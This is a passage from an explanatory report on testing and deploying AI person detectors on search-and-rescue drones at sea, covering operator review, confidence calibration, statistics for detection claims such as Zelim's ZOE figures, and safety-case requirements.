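A system can also discard the detections it is least sure of. In *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024) found that correct and false detections overlap in uncertainty, so any cut-off that removes false ones also removes some correct ones. Because the harm from each error is hard to quantify, they let the user set a target instead. The user can ask to keep 95% of correct detections, and the method finds the cut-off that removes the most false ones. The user can also ask to remove 95% of false detections and accept the resulting loss of correct ones.

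Their uncertainty measure is a weighted sum of the entropy of the class scores and the detector's estimate of the error in the box's edges. The entropy is high when several classes have similar scores. The edge error is divided by the size of the box, so a two-pixel error counts for more on a small target. An optimiser sets the weights using labelled images. It gave almost no weight to the position uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout, which raised the processing time from 35 to 190 milliseconds per image. A single-pass version worked about as well and took 32 milliseconds.

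The method removed about 72% of false detections on the driving dataset KITTI and 38% on BDD100K, a more varied set of road scenes, while discarding no more than 5% of correct detections. With the same limit, separate uncertainties without calibration or scaling by box size removed at most 15% and 2%, respectively.

Despite those percentages, the filter can remove more correct detections than false ones when false detections are rare. KITTI had about 20 false detections for every 1,000 correct ones, so the filter would remove roughly 14 false detections and 50 correct ones. BDD100K had about 310 false detections per 1,000 correct ones, and there the filter removed more than two false detections for each correct one it lost. Even at that ratio, the filter would do more harm than good for a crew that considers a miss 55 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier 44-minute search.

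Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues point out that rejection can only lower recall, since it never adds a detection. A search drone should therefore defer doubtful detections instead of deleting them. A detection too uncertain for an automatic drop can still trigger a second look or go to an operator, so the person waits longer but stays in the search. The same budget could then limit how many real people the drone delays.

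### When people receive the alarms

Deferral works only if someone can review the images, and there can be many. In the wilderness search mentioned earlier, for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who disappeared in Nara, Japan, in April 2023, drone teams collected 98.9 GB of photographs and video, from which they extracted 18,759 images (Manzini and Murphy, 2023, *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*).

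An anomaly detector, which looks for unusual colours, picked out 5,234 images. People checked all of them and found nothing worth passing to the search teams. A person detector picked out 1,377 images, and the checkers passed on four. Neither method led to Wu-Murad. On the test images from its training dataset, the person detector had found 91% of people, and 83% of the boxes it drew had been correct.

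At ten seconds per image, checking the 1,377 images the person detector flagged takes under four hours, compared with 52 hours for the full set. But the detector had missed members of the search team, so nobody could safely skip the other 17,382. Its miss rate for Wu-Murad is unknown because she may not have been in any of the images. The forest was dense, and the flights probably didn't cover the whole area.

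*Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Murphy and Manzini, 2023) notes that people who check drone images are often tired from the search, overlook objects and may not examine the whole picture. Murphy and Manzini recommend a 60% overlap between photographs so that every spot appears in at least two, which gives the checker a second view without another flight. They knew of only three real searches that had used detection software by 2023. The one success was in Poland, where the missing person was walking in the open.

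The people who checked the Wu-Murad images worked after the official search had ended, without the time pressure of a rescue. Barr, Levy and colleagues studied live alarms in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), using a simulation with one operator and six drones over a town. When a detection passes a low threshold, the drone scans around the object and sends the operator an alert that expires. Above a high threshold, the drone stops and waits for the operator to answer.

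Waiting drones can use up the operator's time quickly. If each of six drones stops once every two minutes and each check takes 20 seconds, the checks take all of the operator's time. Barr and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced operators had difficulty with three or more drones in complex settings. Their own participants, mostly technology workers and computer science students, believed they could manage about seven.

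When operators were then given software that suggested what to do next, such as which alert to answer or whether to change a threshold, they found 20% more targets and the drones scanned 26% more of the area. Operators adjusted the search settings nearly seven times per 20-minute session with the software, compared with about twice without it.

Barr and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if eight of the operators had changed the two thresholds halfway through. Raising them gave the most targets for five operators, leaving them unchanged was best for three, and lowering them was best for none. This fits the earlier calculation in which extra alarms reduced the chance of a rescue, although these operators didn't have to deal with the sea, glare or a drowning person. The study doesn't report how many real targets the operators rejected or how long they took over each alert, the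 two figures a rescue team would most need.

Operators may also accept wrong answers from an AI. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, 116 people flew a simulated drone and chose whether to inspect each checkpoint themselves or leave it to an automatic system. They chose the automatic system 71% of the time, and 74% of all inspections were correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants dropped their own answer for wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

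Rescue professionals may be less prone to this kind of over-reliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result.

These experiments mostly concern wrong advice that the person can see, but a detector that misses a swimmer gives no advice. According to *AegisBench*, a failing detector mostly stops finding people rather than putting boxes in the wrong place, so the operator sees no obvious error. In the *Teammates Instead of Tools* simulation, operators watched live video from four drones and could photograph targets they thought the drones had missed. A sea-search display could offer the same option and warn the operator when the detector is known to fail in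 the current light or sea state.

### Does showing the confidence help?

An operator can use confidence values to decide which pictures to open first, but people seldom notice when those values are wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to say which city a photograph showed. Each person answered, saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

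The AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence was accurate, 7.2 points when its confidence was too high and 6.5 points when it was too low. People followed more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one. Only 26% of those advised by the overconfident AI and 29% of those advised by the underconfident one recognised that its confidence was inaccurate.

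In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters then recognised the error. But they also trusted the AI's answers less and rejected more of its correct advice, so their results did not improve significantly. Correcting the scores may therefore work better than warning people that "scores are too high today".

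Every group saw a percentage, so the experiments don't show whether displaying confidence is better than leaving it out. Participants also chose between three cities with advice that was usually right, whereas an operator at sea gets mostly false alarms. A picture with a well-calibrated 2% chance of showing a person may deserve a check, but an operator who sees "2%" could easily dismiss it without opening it. Instead of showing a percentage, the display could rank the pictures and mark the ones that need an answer.

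The operator can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose they judge from the picture alone that a dark speck has a 50% chance of being a person, and the detector gives it a calibrated score of 0.8. If both judgements rest on the same few pixels, the score is not independent evidence. Operators could keep their judgement separate by looking at the picture before seeing the score, though this would add a few seconds per alarm.

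### Confirmation before a drop

The Indian drones release a lifebuoy only on an operator's command, whereas the Danish team wants its drone to act alone. An operator can recognise a buoy, notice that the detected person is a rescue swimmer, and see whether the float would land on someone's head. Operators also provide a safeguard when new conditions make the detector's scores unreliable. But confirmation takes time, and the operator may wrongly reject a detection of a real person.

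How much delay is acceptable depends on the probability. Suppose a wasted float again costs 20 points and the person's chance of survival falls by 5 points per minute without one. The table shows the longest delay at which asking first still does more good than harm, for an operator who makes no mistakes and for one who rejects one real person in 20, at a cost of 60 points each time:

| Probability that a person is there | Operator makes no mistakes | Operator rejects 1 real person in 20 |
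|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 minutes | 3 minutes 24 seconds |
| 0.80 | 1 minute | 24 seconds |
| 0.95 | 13 seconds | no delay is acceptable |

At a score of 0.95, consulting the fallible operator does more harm than good, even if the answer is instant. This argument for an automatic drop assumes that 95% of detections with that score are people. If only half are, the crew should be willing to wait more than three minutes for an answer, and a drone that acts alone would waste half the floats it drops at that score.

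Confirmation is also easier to justify when the person has a life jacket. If their chance of survival falls by only half a percentage point per minute, an operator who makes no mistakes can spend about two minutes confirming, even at 0.95. Confirmation is hardest to justify for someone without flotation who has already been in the water for several minutes.

Much of the delay is avoidable. If the drone sends the picture at the first detection and needs 20 seconds to descend, an operator who answers within 15 seconds adds no delay. While descending, the drone can also take closer images and move to one side of the person.

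The crew still has to decide in advance what the drone does if the operator doesn't respond. Sandino and colleagues note that a failed radio link can seriously compromise a drone that depends on its pilot. In Barr and colleagues' simulation, a drone with a high-confidence detection waits until the operator responds. At sea, this could leave it hovering over a drowning person without dropping its float. A drone could instead drop the float after a short countdown unless the operator objects, if it has a close view, a clear drop point and a probability above the threshold for an immediate drop. Below that threshold, it should keep the person in view, send the position to the boat and keep requesting a response.

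## How much testing a claimed detection rate needs

Zelim, a company in Edinburgh, sells ZOE, AI software that searches images from almost any camera for people in the water. Karpowicz, who covered a 2024 demonstration for the trade magazine *WorkBoat*, reported an "objectively measured 96.8% person in water detection accuracy from 337m". A search coordinator would need to know what the 96.8% is a percentage of before using 0.968 as a probability of detection (POD) or relying on it to let a drone drop floats.

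The word "accuracy" leaves a lot of room. Suppose 90% of the test frames show empty water and the software correctly leaves all of them blank. It then reaches 96.8% by finding the person in only 68% of the remaining frames, a miss rate of 32%. Nothing suggests that Zelim counted this way, but the published sentence doesn't rule it out. To use the figure, a reader would need six facts that the article leaves out:

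| Missing fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Unit counted | The percentage could refer to frames, boxes, people or whole passes |
| Number of independent trials | 30 hits in 31 trials and 968 in 1,000 both give about 96.8% |
| Sea state and light | A calm sea under cloud has no whitecaps and little glare |
| Target | An orange life jacket is easier to see than a wet head |
| False-alarm rate | A lower alarm threshold finds more people but also flags more buoys |
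| Who measured it | A maker can choose the day, the place and the runs to count |

*Wave of the future*, a case study from the British government's Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), gives 96% from 300 m in one passage and from over 330 m in another, again without these details. DASA helped fund ZOE's development, so the case study is not an independent check.

### From trials to a miss rate

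One trial is one pass over one person, which ends in a hit or a miss. A detector that misses 5% of people has a 0.95^*n* chance of completing *n* independent trials without a miss, which is 4.8% for 59 trials. A detector with a higher miss rate would have an even smaller chance. Testers who see no misses in 59 trials can therefore claim a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Claiming a rate below 1% takes 299 trials without a miss. With no misses, the upper limit at 95% confidence is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

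Conformal risk control needed only 19 cases for a 5% limit, because its limit only has to hold on average over possible calibration sets. The 59 trials support a stronger statement about the one detector and threshold under test. They have to be new trials, not the ones used to choose the threshold.

A test that allows no misses fails many good detectors. One that finds 96.8% of people has only a 15% chance of completing 59 trials without a miss. Testers can allow some misses if they fix the number of trials and allowed misses in advance. To support the same 5% limit, they need 93 trials if they allow one miss, 124 if they allow two, or 153 if they allow three. Even so, a detector with a true rate of 96.8% needs about 800 trials to have an 80% chance of showing that it misses fewer than 5%, because its true miss rate of 3.2% is so close to that limit.

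A pass doesn't count if it came from repeating a failed test until the detector passed. A detector that misses exactly 5% of people has a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten 59-trial tests, so a maker who publishes only the successful test could mislead buyers even if the published results are accurate.

The same observed rate can support very different claims:

| Hits / trials | Observed detection rate | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
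|---|---|---|
| 30 / 31 | 96.8% | 14.4% |
| 121 / 125 | 96.8% | 7.2% |
| 968 / 1,000 | 96.8% | 4.3% |

### A thousand frames can be worth one trial

This arithmetic assumes independent trials, but video frames are far from independent. The correlation ρ measures how alike the results are in frames from the same pass. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different passes, and 1 if each pass is all hits or all misses.

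If each of *m* frames has a variance of σ² and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of frames by it gives the number of independent frames that would provide the same information. For 1,000 frames of one pass with a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.9 = 900.1, so the video provides as much information as 1,000/900.1, or about 1.1, independent frames.

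Filming the same passes at a higher frame rate hardly helps. With the same correlation, 60 passes of 100 frames each provide as much information as 67 independent frames. Filming 1,000 frames per pass raises the total from 6,000 frames to 60,000, but the equivalent number of independent frames is still 67.

A team can estimate ρ by dividing the variance in recall between passes by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall recall. In the earlier example, the detector boxes half of the people in 95% of frames and the other half in 5%. The variance between people is 0.45², or 0.2025, and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25, so the correlation is 0.81. The team can also resample whole passes when calculating the uncertainty, as Argüello Ron and colleagues did with whole images of terrain.

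Counting passes instead of frames removes only part of the problem, because passes over the same person on the same afternoon are also alike. Suppose a team flies ten passes over each of six volunteers, and the correlation between passes over one volunteer is 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so the 60 passes provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. If the detector missed nobody, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 17%, instead of the 5% that 60 independent passes would give. A test without misses can't be used to estimate the correlation, because every pass had the same result. The team then has to use a value from an earlier test or, more cautiously, count each volunteer as one trial.

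A real search shows how similar repeated passes can be. In Ocean News' *Zelim ZOE Intelligent Detection System Named a Game-Changer in SAR Operations*, Matthew Mitchell, a former US Coast Guard officer who now works for Zelim, recalls four people, all with flotation devices, whose fishing boat capsized 70 miles off the US coast in March 2009. Rescue teams flew over them many times without seeing them, and three died.

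### Splitting the test by condition

An overall miss rate below 5% can hide a much higher one in whitecaps, so a team may want to test each combination of conditions separately. The number of trials multiplies with every condition it adds:

| Conditions tested separately | Combinations | Trials for a miss rate below 5% | Trials for a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 59 | 299 |
| Four height bands | 4 | 236 | 1,196 |
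| Also three kinds of light | 12 | 708 | 3,588 |
| Also three sea states | 36 | 2,124 | 10,764 |
| Also three types of target | 108 | 6,372 | 32,292 |

These minimums assume the detector misses no one in any trial, and they give 95% confidence only for each combination separately. A detector that misses 5% of people in every combination would pass in about five of the 108 by luck. For 95% confidence in all 108 at once, a simple correction raises the minimum from 59 to 150 trials per combination, or 16,200 in total.

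Trials at sea need a lot of people and equipment. For one three-hour period around sunset, Connelly used an 87-foot patrol boat, an aircraft, four auxiliary vessels and 19 observers. A drone test can be much smaller, but at 20 independent passes a day, 6,372 passes would still take 319 days. Some of those days would need to have rough seas, when the support boats may not be able to go out.

The easiest way to reduce the amount of testing is to claim a detection rate for fewer conditions. A team that flies at one height, in daylight, with waves below a metre, needs to test only one combination for each type of target. If it later wants to fly at night, it can test that separately.

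A test can also spread a smaller number of trials evenly. With 360 passes over 36 combinations of conditions, each height band gets 90 passes and each sea state gets 120, which is enough to notice if one of them is much worse. But each combination gets only ten passes, and even ten hits out of ten are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. A weakness that appears only in low sun at the greatest height could easily go unnoticed.

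A team should first run a small test across all the combinations, then give most of the remaining trials to those with the worst results. Testing only the hardest combination, on the assumption that the others are easier, works only if the team knows which one is hardest, and that can be difficult to predict. More height should make people harder to see, yet on SeaDronesSee the scores were better in the high images, and a thermal camera may perform worst in daytime.

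### Mannequins, volunteers and synthetic images

Testers can't put an unconscious person into a rough sea, so every trial uses a substitute. A mannequin can float face down for hours in water where a volunteer would be at risk, and it is a reasonable match for the size, outline and stillness of an unconscious person if it floats as low as a body does. It doesn't wave or swim, though, and its temperature is unrealistic. An unheated mannequin is too cold, because it stays close to the temperature of the water, while one with a heated vest, as in the Danish tests, is too warm.

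Volunteers in test flights have real skin and wet hair, they move naturally, and their heads cool as they would in an accident. However, they are healthy, usually in calm water and close to a safety boat. A detector may do well on them and still fail on someone exhausted between breaking waves. The safety boat can also show an operator where to look, so the boat should sometimes wait beside an empty patch of water.

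Synthetic images can cover all 108 combinations in an afternoon and are good for finding weaknesses. If the detector fails whenever the simulated sun is low, the team knows what to test at sea. But a success on a synthetic image can't count as one of the 59 trials, because the renderer may have left out something that causes misses, such as the way foam breaks up the outline of a head. A similar problem appeared in the terrain study, where corrections fitted to renderings of an arena made YOLO's scores much worse on photographs of the real arena.

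A team can measure how well a mannequin substitutes for a real person by flying paired passes over a mannequin and a volunteer in the same water. Suppose that in 100 pairs the detector finds only the mannequin eight times and only the volunteer twice. In this sample, the mannequin overstates the detection rate by six percentage points. If the two were equally easy to detect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time, so the team would need more pairs before applying a correction.

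### ISO 21195 and the 90-day trial

ZOE's second published detection rate comes from a more demanding process. According to *Zelim's ZOE Becomes First Fully Certified Man-Overboard Detection System* (2026), a Zelim press release published by The Maritime Executive, the classification society Lloyd's Register certified ZOE to ISO 21195 after a 90-day trial on the cruise ship *Ambition*. ZOE detected 97% of simulated falls and raised less than one false alarm a day.

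The standard, ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2020), covers systems that detect a person going overboard who carries no alarm device. Laursen, in *Beating the Human Eye at Person Overboard Detection*, gives its two main requirements as a detection probability of at least 95% and no more than one false alarm a day. Marine Business News' *MARSS successfully completes ISO 21195 Phase 3 testing for MOBtronic man-overboard detection*, which covers a rival system, gives the same 95% and an average of fewer than one false alarm a day. ISO confirmed the standard as current in December 2025.

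Both requirements apply in waves up to 2.5 m, without rain or snow, and at ship speeds up to 25 knots. The system has to detect people taller than 1.466 m, and testers use a manikin of a specified size. Outside these limits performance may degrade, and ISO says "it is not currently possible to quantify that degradation". Zelim's chief executive says the winter trial included challenging weather, but the announcement doesn't break down the 97% figure by sea state.

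The 90 days mainly test the false-alarm rate. The strength of the evidence for the detection rate depends on how many times the testers dropped something overboard, and Zelim doesn't give that number. If they made 100 drops and ZOE missed three, the upper limit on its miss rate is 7.6%. With the same observed detection rate of 97%, it would take roughly 340 drops to show a miss rate below 5%. The certificate means that ZOE met the standard, which is an advantage over the 96.8% figure, but a pass doesn't necessarily establish a true detection rate above 95%. If the pass mark were 95 detections in 100 drops, a system with a true miss rate of 8% would pass 18% of the time.

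MARSS has published more about its test, although this account also comes from the manufacturer. An independent classification body took part in more than 100 launches at different positions, distances from the hull, falling speeds and times of day, and the system detected all of them. If the launches were independent of each other, they support a miss rate below 3%. Over more than 90 days, the system averaged 0.45 false alarms a day, about 40 in total. That is enough to conclude that the average on that ship is well below one a day, unless most of the alarms came from a few unusual days.

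Some of the reporting on ZOE is less precise than the certificate. New Atlas' *New vision system trims the terror of "man overboard"* gives a rate of one false alarm a day, while the certificate gives less than one. Zelim calls ZOE the first system able to detect both adults and children "using ISO 21195", but acknowledges in the same release that the standard doesn't require child detection. New Atlas notes that the tests on children and infants were not part of the certification.

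The industry is also small. MarineLink (2026) reports that Zelim's new sales director, Mike Collier, came from MARSS and had led the working group that developed ISO 21195. This is not improper, because standards bodies need people who know the equipment, but it makes an independent tester more valuable.

### A falling person and a head in the water

The certified rate can't be applied to a drone search, even though 97% and 96.8% are close. A shipboard system watches a fixed zone that extends at least 8 m out from the hull, and a whole body passes through it from top to bottom. After a fall of 20 m, a person covers the last 5 m above the water in about 0.27 seconds, or eight frames at 30 frames per second. The system has only one brief chance to detect the fall, but the area it has to watch is known in advance and its cameras stay in the same position on the ship.

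A drone looks for someone who is already in the water, perhaps with only their head showing. The camera and the waves move, but the person may hardly move at all, so a fall detector that had learned to recognise rapid downward motion would be useless. The drone may get dozens of frames and a second pass, but it has to search a large area for a target a few pixels wide.

False alarms also have different causes on ships and drones. Around a ship, they come from birds, cleaning work and the ship's own operations. Laursen describes how engineers at the sensor company SICK threw deck chairs overboard and dangled a large dummy bird from a fishing rod to teach their system what to ignore. A drone's system needs similar training with buoys, whitecaps and glare.

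The unit of the false-alarm limit also needs changing. At a rate of one false alarm per 24 hours of operation, a drone would raise one in every 48 half-hour flights. That limit is probably stricter than a search needs. A ship's crew gets these alarms every day, and if one person falls overboard each year, 365 out of 366 alarms will be false. ISO therefore requires an operator to review every alarm, with video available within five seconds. A drone crew flies because someone is probably in the water, so it could tolerate far more false alarms per hour. A limit per square kilometre would show more directly how much search time false alarms use up.

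### What ZOE has shown from the air

ZOE has also flown on drones. OEDigital's *Zelim Showcases Its MOB Detection Solution in Canada* reports a demonstration in British Columbia in September 2024 with CASARA, a Canadian volunteer organisation for air search and rescue. The drones flew along the coast with mannequins floating offshore. According to Laursen, ZOE identified the mannequins correctly and ignored buoys, lobster pots and reflections that human observers mistook for people. This demonstration was much closer to a real drone search than the cruise-ship trial, but the published accounts don't give the number of mannequins, passes or misses.

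DASA adds that ZOE produced "no false positives" in a Canadian air force exercise that year. How much this shows about the false-alarm rate depends on how long the system was running. With no false alarms in *T* hours, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/*T* an hour, so two hours of flying would be compatible with up to 1.5 false alarms an hour, and 60 hours with up to one every 20 hours.

A Zelim director told Laursen that coast guards assume a POD of 20% for one search pass. This can't be compared directly with Zelim's 96.8%, because a POD covers everyone in the area, visible or not, whereas Zelim's figure is for people at a stated distance. The two figures therefore don't show that the software is nearly five times as good as a human lookout. A fair test would have the software and human lookouts search for the same hidden targets on the same flights.

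Sea Technology's *Zelim to Develop AI for USCG SAR* reports that the US Coast Guard's research centre and Zelim agreed to find an objective way of measuring how well AI detection works in various conditions, compared with accepted standards. Search planners need such measurements. Mitchell, who oversaw the development of the Coast Guard's search-planning systems, says in Ocean News that planners can reliably include only three of the service's 20 sensor types in their search plans, because nobody knows enough about how the others perform.

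Mitchell, who arranged the agreement and now works for Zelim, also says the Coast Guard's feedback on ZOE was "overwhelmingly positive", but he gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of trials. The Coast Guard doesn't appear to have published any results of the evaluation, so no public data supports either the 96.8% or the praise.

Better data may come from elsewhere in the Coast Guard. In a notice on HigherGov, a site that lists government contracts, the Coast Guard seeks support vessels for three large field experiments between September 2026 and October 2027. The experiments are meant to measure how well sensors find small, medium and large targets in different conditions, using life rafts and person-in-water manikins moored at known positions. If the Coast Guard publishes the hits, misses and distances for each sensor, planners could use them to calculate sweep widths.

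## What a safety case and the rules would require

A safety case shows a coastguard what test results justify. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a drone might search by day and send possible sightings to a coastguard operator, who decides how to respond.

The safety case starts with the operating conditions. Here, the drone flies at 60 m and 10 m/s with a colour camera pointing straight down. The sun is at least 20° above the horizon, waves are below a metre, and there is no rain or fog. The target is an adult, with or without a life jacket, whose head is above the water for at least part of each pass. From 60 m, a 24 mm-equivalent lens covers a strip 90 m wide. A head measures about 6 by 9 pixels in an image 3,840 pixels wide, and stays in view for about five seconds.

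Many emergencies happen outside these conditions. The crew can still fly the drone at night, because an operator can check any alarm it raises. But if it raises no alarm, the crew can't count the water as searched.

### What the drone has to beat

A coastguard with boats and lookouts should compare the search it would run with the drone to the search it would run without it. Requiring perfect detection would ground every drone, including those that would save lives. Almost any detector would pass a comparison with no search at all, so that comparison is fair only where nothing else can arrive in time.

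Suppose the person has an 80% chance of being in area A and a 20% chance of being in area B. A boat has time to search one of them, with a probability of detection (POD) of 0.7. Without a drone, the boat searches A and has a 56% chance of finding the person. With a drone, the coordinator sends the drone to A and the boat to B:

| Drone's true POD | Chance of finding the person |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 82% |
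| 0.525 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 30% |

A drone with a probability of detection of 0.2 nearly halves the person's chance of being found, because the boat leaves A to the drone. If both had searched A, the chance would have risen from 56% to 61%, assuming that drone and boat miss people independently. A poor detector can therefore be worth flying in addition to the usual search but dangerous when it replaces part of that search.

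A comparison with a human crew should include time as well as detection rates, since a drone that arrives ten minutes before the boat may save someone even if it misses more people. But matching a human crew isn't enough to justify the probability of detection (POD) on the search map. If lookouts find 20% of people and the drone finds 30%, the drone is better but still misses 70%, so the water it has covered can't be treated as clear.

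The top claim is therefore that, within the operating conditions, the person is at least as likely to be found in time in a search with the drone as in the same search without it, and that the map never shows a higher probability of detection (POD) for the drone than the trials support.

### The claims and what would defeat them

The top claim depends on six narrower ones. For each, the table gives illustrative limits, the evidence needed and a defeater, which is a finding that would undermine the claim even if the tests went well:

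| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection:** the detector raises an alarm for at least 92% of people in one pass | Passes over new volunteers and mannequins, with and without life jackets | People without life jackets fall below 92% |
| **Calibration:** the probability shown with an alarm matches how often such alarms are people | Alarm rates on people and on empty water, for each band of scores | The probability ignores how likely a person was to be there |
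| **False alarms:** no more than two per square kilometre | Flights over empty water with buoys, birds and glare | The search area is full of fishing floats |
| **Unsuitable conditions:** the system warns on at least 90% of flights that leave the stated range | Deliberate flights in bigger waves, haze and low sun | The detector fails in a condition that triggers no warning |
| **Operator response:** the operator accepts at least 95% of real alarms within 30 seconds | Exercises of realistic length with few real targets | The operator also has to run a second drone |
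| **Marking searched areas:** the map credits each area with a POD of 0.85 at most | Replays of trials with tracked dummies | Other crews find too many people in water marked as searched |

The 0.85 comes from three of these steps. If the camera covers 98% of the planned water, the detector raises an alarm for 92% of the people there, and the operator accepts 95% of those alarms, POD is 0.98 × 0.92 × 0.95, or 0.86. The multiplication works only if testers measure the operator's 95% on alarms the detector raises, including the faint ones, because a set of clear pictures would give too high a figure. The three estimates also have errors, so the team should check the result in full rehearsals with hidden dummies and a working operator. For the detection claim alone, each target group needs at least 36 independent passes without a miss.

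The calibration claim has to account for the search map's estimate of how likely the person is to be in each area. Suppose the software raises high-scoring alarms on 40% of people and once in every 10 km² of empty water. In a square kilometre with a 50% chance of containing the person, we would expect 0.2 real alarms and 0.1 false ones, so an alarm has a 67% chance of being real. If the area has only a 5% chance of containing the person, that drops to 17%. Software that always displayed 67% would mislead the operator in the less likely areas. The safety case could omit this claim if the display only ranked pictures from one camera within one area.

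The evidence on false alarms comes from counting them over a known area. If the drone raises 20 false alarms over 20 km² of empty water, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 1.5 per square kilometre, which supports the claim. But if most of the alarms came from one cluster of lobster pots, they are not independent, and the limit could be much higher.

The drone can read its height and camera angle from its instruments and calculate the sun's position from the time and place. It can't measure haze or wave height as easily, so warnings about those conditions need more testing. Missed warnings also weaken the detection claim. Suppose the detector finds 94% of people within the stated conditions and 20% outside them, and one flight in ten strays outside. If the system catches 90% of those flights and the crew discards them, the detector finds 93% of people across the remaining flights.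 If it catches only half, the figure drops to 90%, below the 92% required. On the flights the system misses, the detector still finds only 20% of people.

Marking an area as searched needs the strictest evidence because nobody checks it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applies a similar principle to AI tools used by aviation organisations. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on that output in a safety-related activity without such a check. An operator verifies each alarm by looking at the picture, but nobody verifies that the frames without alarms contained no people unless someone watches all the footage. A coastguard that adopted this principle would need stronger evidence for the "searched" mark than for the alarms, even though both come from the same detector.

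The map should not show a higher probability of detection (POD) for a second pass until trials have measured how much a second pass adds. Testers can check the marking by comparing the map with the true positions of tracked dummies. At a POD of 0.85, the system should fail to report about 15% of the dummies in water marked as searched. A much higher share means the map marks water as searched too soon.

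### If the drone drops a float without confirmation

A drone that drops automatically has to do better than the same drone with an operator who approves or rejects the drop while the drone descends, not just better than a search without a drone. If the operator adds no delay, an automatic drop has little benefit except when the radio link fails or the operator doesn't respond.

The safety case for a drone that drops floats also needs claims that are unnecessary for a drone that only sends alerts. Calibration becomes essential near the drop threshold, which was 0.89 in the earlier example. To show that at least 90% of its drops are at people, the drone would need to make 29 correct drop decisions in a row, in trials with a realistic number of buoys and other decoys. The trials should also include people who don't need a float, such as rescue swimmers and bathers.

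The float has to land close to the person without hitting them. If its landing error has a standard deviation of 1.5 m in each direction, aiming straight at the person puts it within half a metre of them about 5% of the time. Aiming 3 m to one side reduces this to under 1%. To support a limit of 1% by testing, the team would need about 300 drops beside a floating target without a strike. The team would also have to show that the float then drifts towards the person, which depends on the wind.

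To cover failures, the safety case would also have to claim that the drone will stay to one side of the person throughout, abandon the drop if someone moves into the landing area, and report the position as doubtful if it may have dropped the float beside a buoy.

### Running the drone after approval

Before each flight, the crew can confirm that the drone carries the approved model and settings, clean the lens, and play a stored clip of a swimmer through the detector. They can also fly over a floating test target near the ship. A failed test would reveal a fault such as a fogged lens or the wrong model file, but a single detection is almost no evidence about the miss rate.

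During a search, a monitor can check that the detector is working by counting its low-scoring boxes on foam and debris, which a working detector produces all the time. Counting the people it finds wouldn't work, because the normal number is zero. If the detector normally draws six of these boxes a minute, and they occur independently, the probability of a minute without one is 0.25%. A monitor that gave a warning after one empty minute would therefore give a false one on about one half-hour flight in 14. Waiting for two empty minutes would almost eliminate false warnings, but if the detector had failed, the drone would by then have covered about 0.11 km² that the crew must search again. Boxes also become rarer over calm water, so the crew needs a separate normal rate for each sea state.

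Argüello Ron and colleagues treat a collapse in emission coverage, like the one in their terrain study, as a reason to reject the model's output and use another method. At sea, the simple colour check from that study could supplement the box count by flagging unfamiliar scenes.

After a warning, the map should revert to its state when the monitors last showed normal operation. The coordinator then plans an ordinary search of that water with boats and lookouts. The drone can stay in the air and send live video, but the crew should not count its empty frames as evidence that no one is there.

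To investigate a miss, the crew needs the full-resolution video, all boxes including those below the threshold, the drone's position and camera angle, the model version and the operator's actions. At 100 megabits per second, half an hour of video takes up 22.5 GB, which is easy to store. If another crew later finds someone in water that the drone had covered, an investigator can replay the flight and work out which step failed:

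| What the replay shows | Claim in doubt |
|---|---|
| The person was never in view | Marking searched areas |
| The person was in view but got no box | Detection |
| A box scored below the threshold | Detection, at the chosen threshold |
| The operator rejected or overlooked the alarm | Operator response |
| The weather was outside the stated range and no warning came | Unsuitable conditions |

A claimed probability of detection of 0.85 implies an average of three misses in 20 cases, so one miss doesn't refute it. If the claim were true, seven or more misses in 20 would have only a 2% chance, so a coastguard could decide in advance to withdraw the claim at that point. It may take years to collect 20 cases in which investigators know that the person was in the searched water. People who are never found don't enter the count, so the recorded miss rate will probably be too low. Regular flights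 over dummies would provide more cases and reveal problems sooner.

A new version of the model needs a new test even if its average performance is better. Suppose the old version raises an alarm on 940 of 1,000 recorded passes and the new one on 950. The new version might detect 40 people the old one missed, but miss 30 the old one detected. If most of those 30 have no life jacket, the update harms the people who have the least time to be rescued. Replaying the old footage can reveal this within hours. A new camera, a new lens or a change to the camera's automatic exposure requires new flights, because the old footage doesn't show what the new setup would record.

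### Aviation rules

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and found many partial techniques but no established method for certifying machine-learning software, such as a drone's person detector. Traditional standards check program code against a written specification, but a detector learns its behaviour from training images. The review also describes ISO/PAS 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. A missed swimmer is usually this kind of hazard, because the camera and the software may both have worked as designed.

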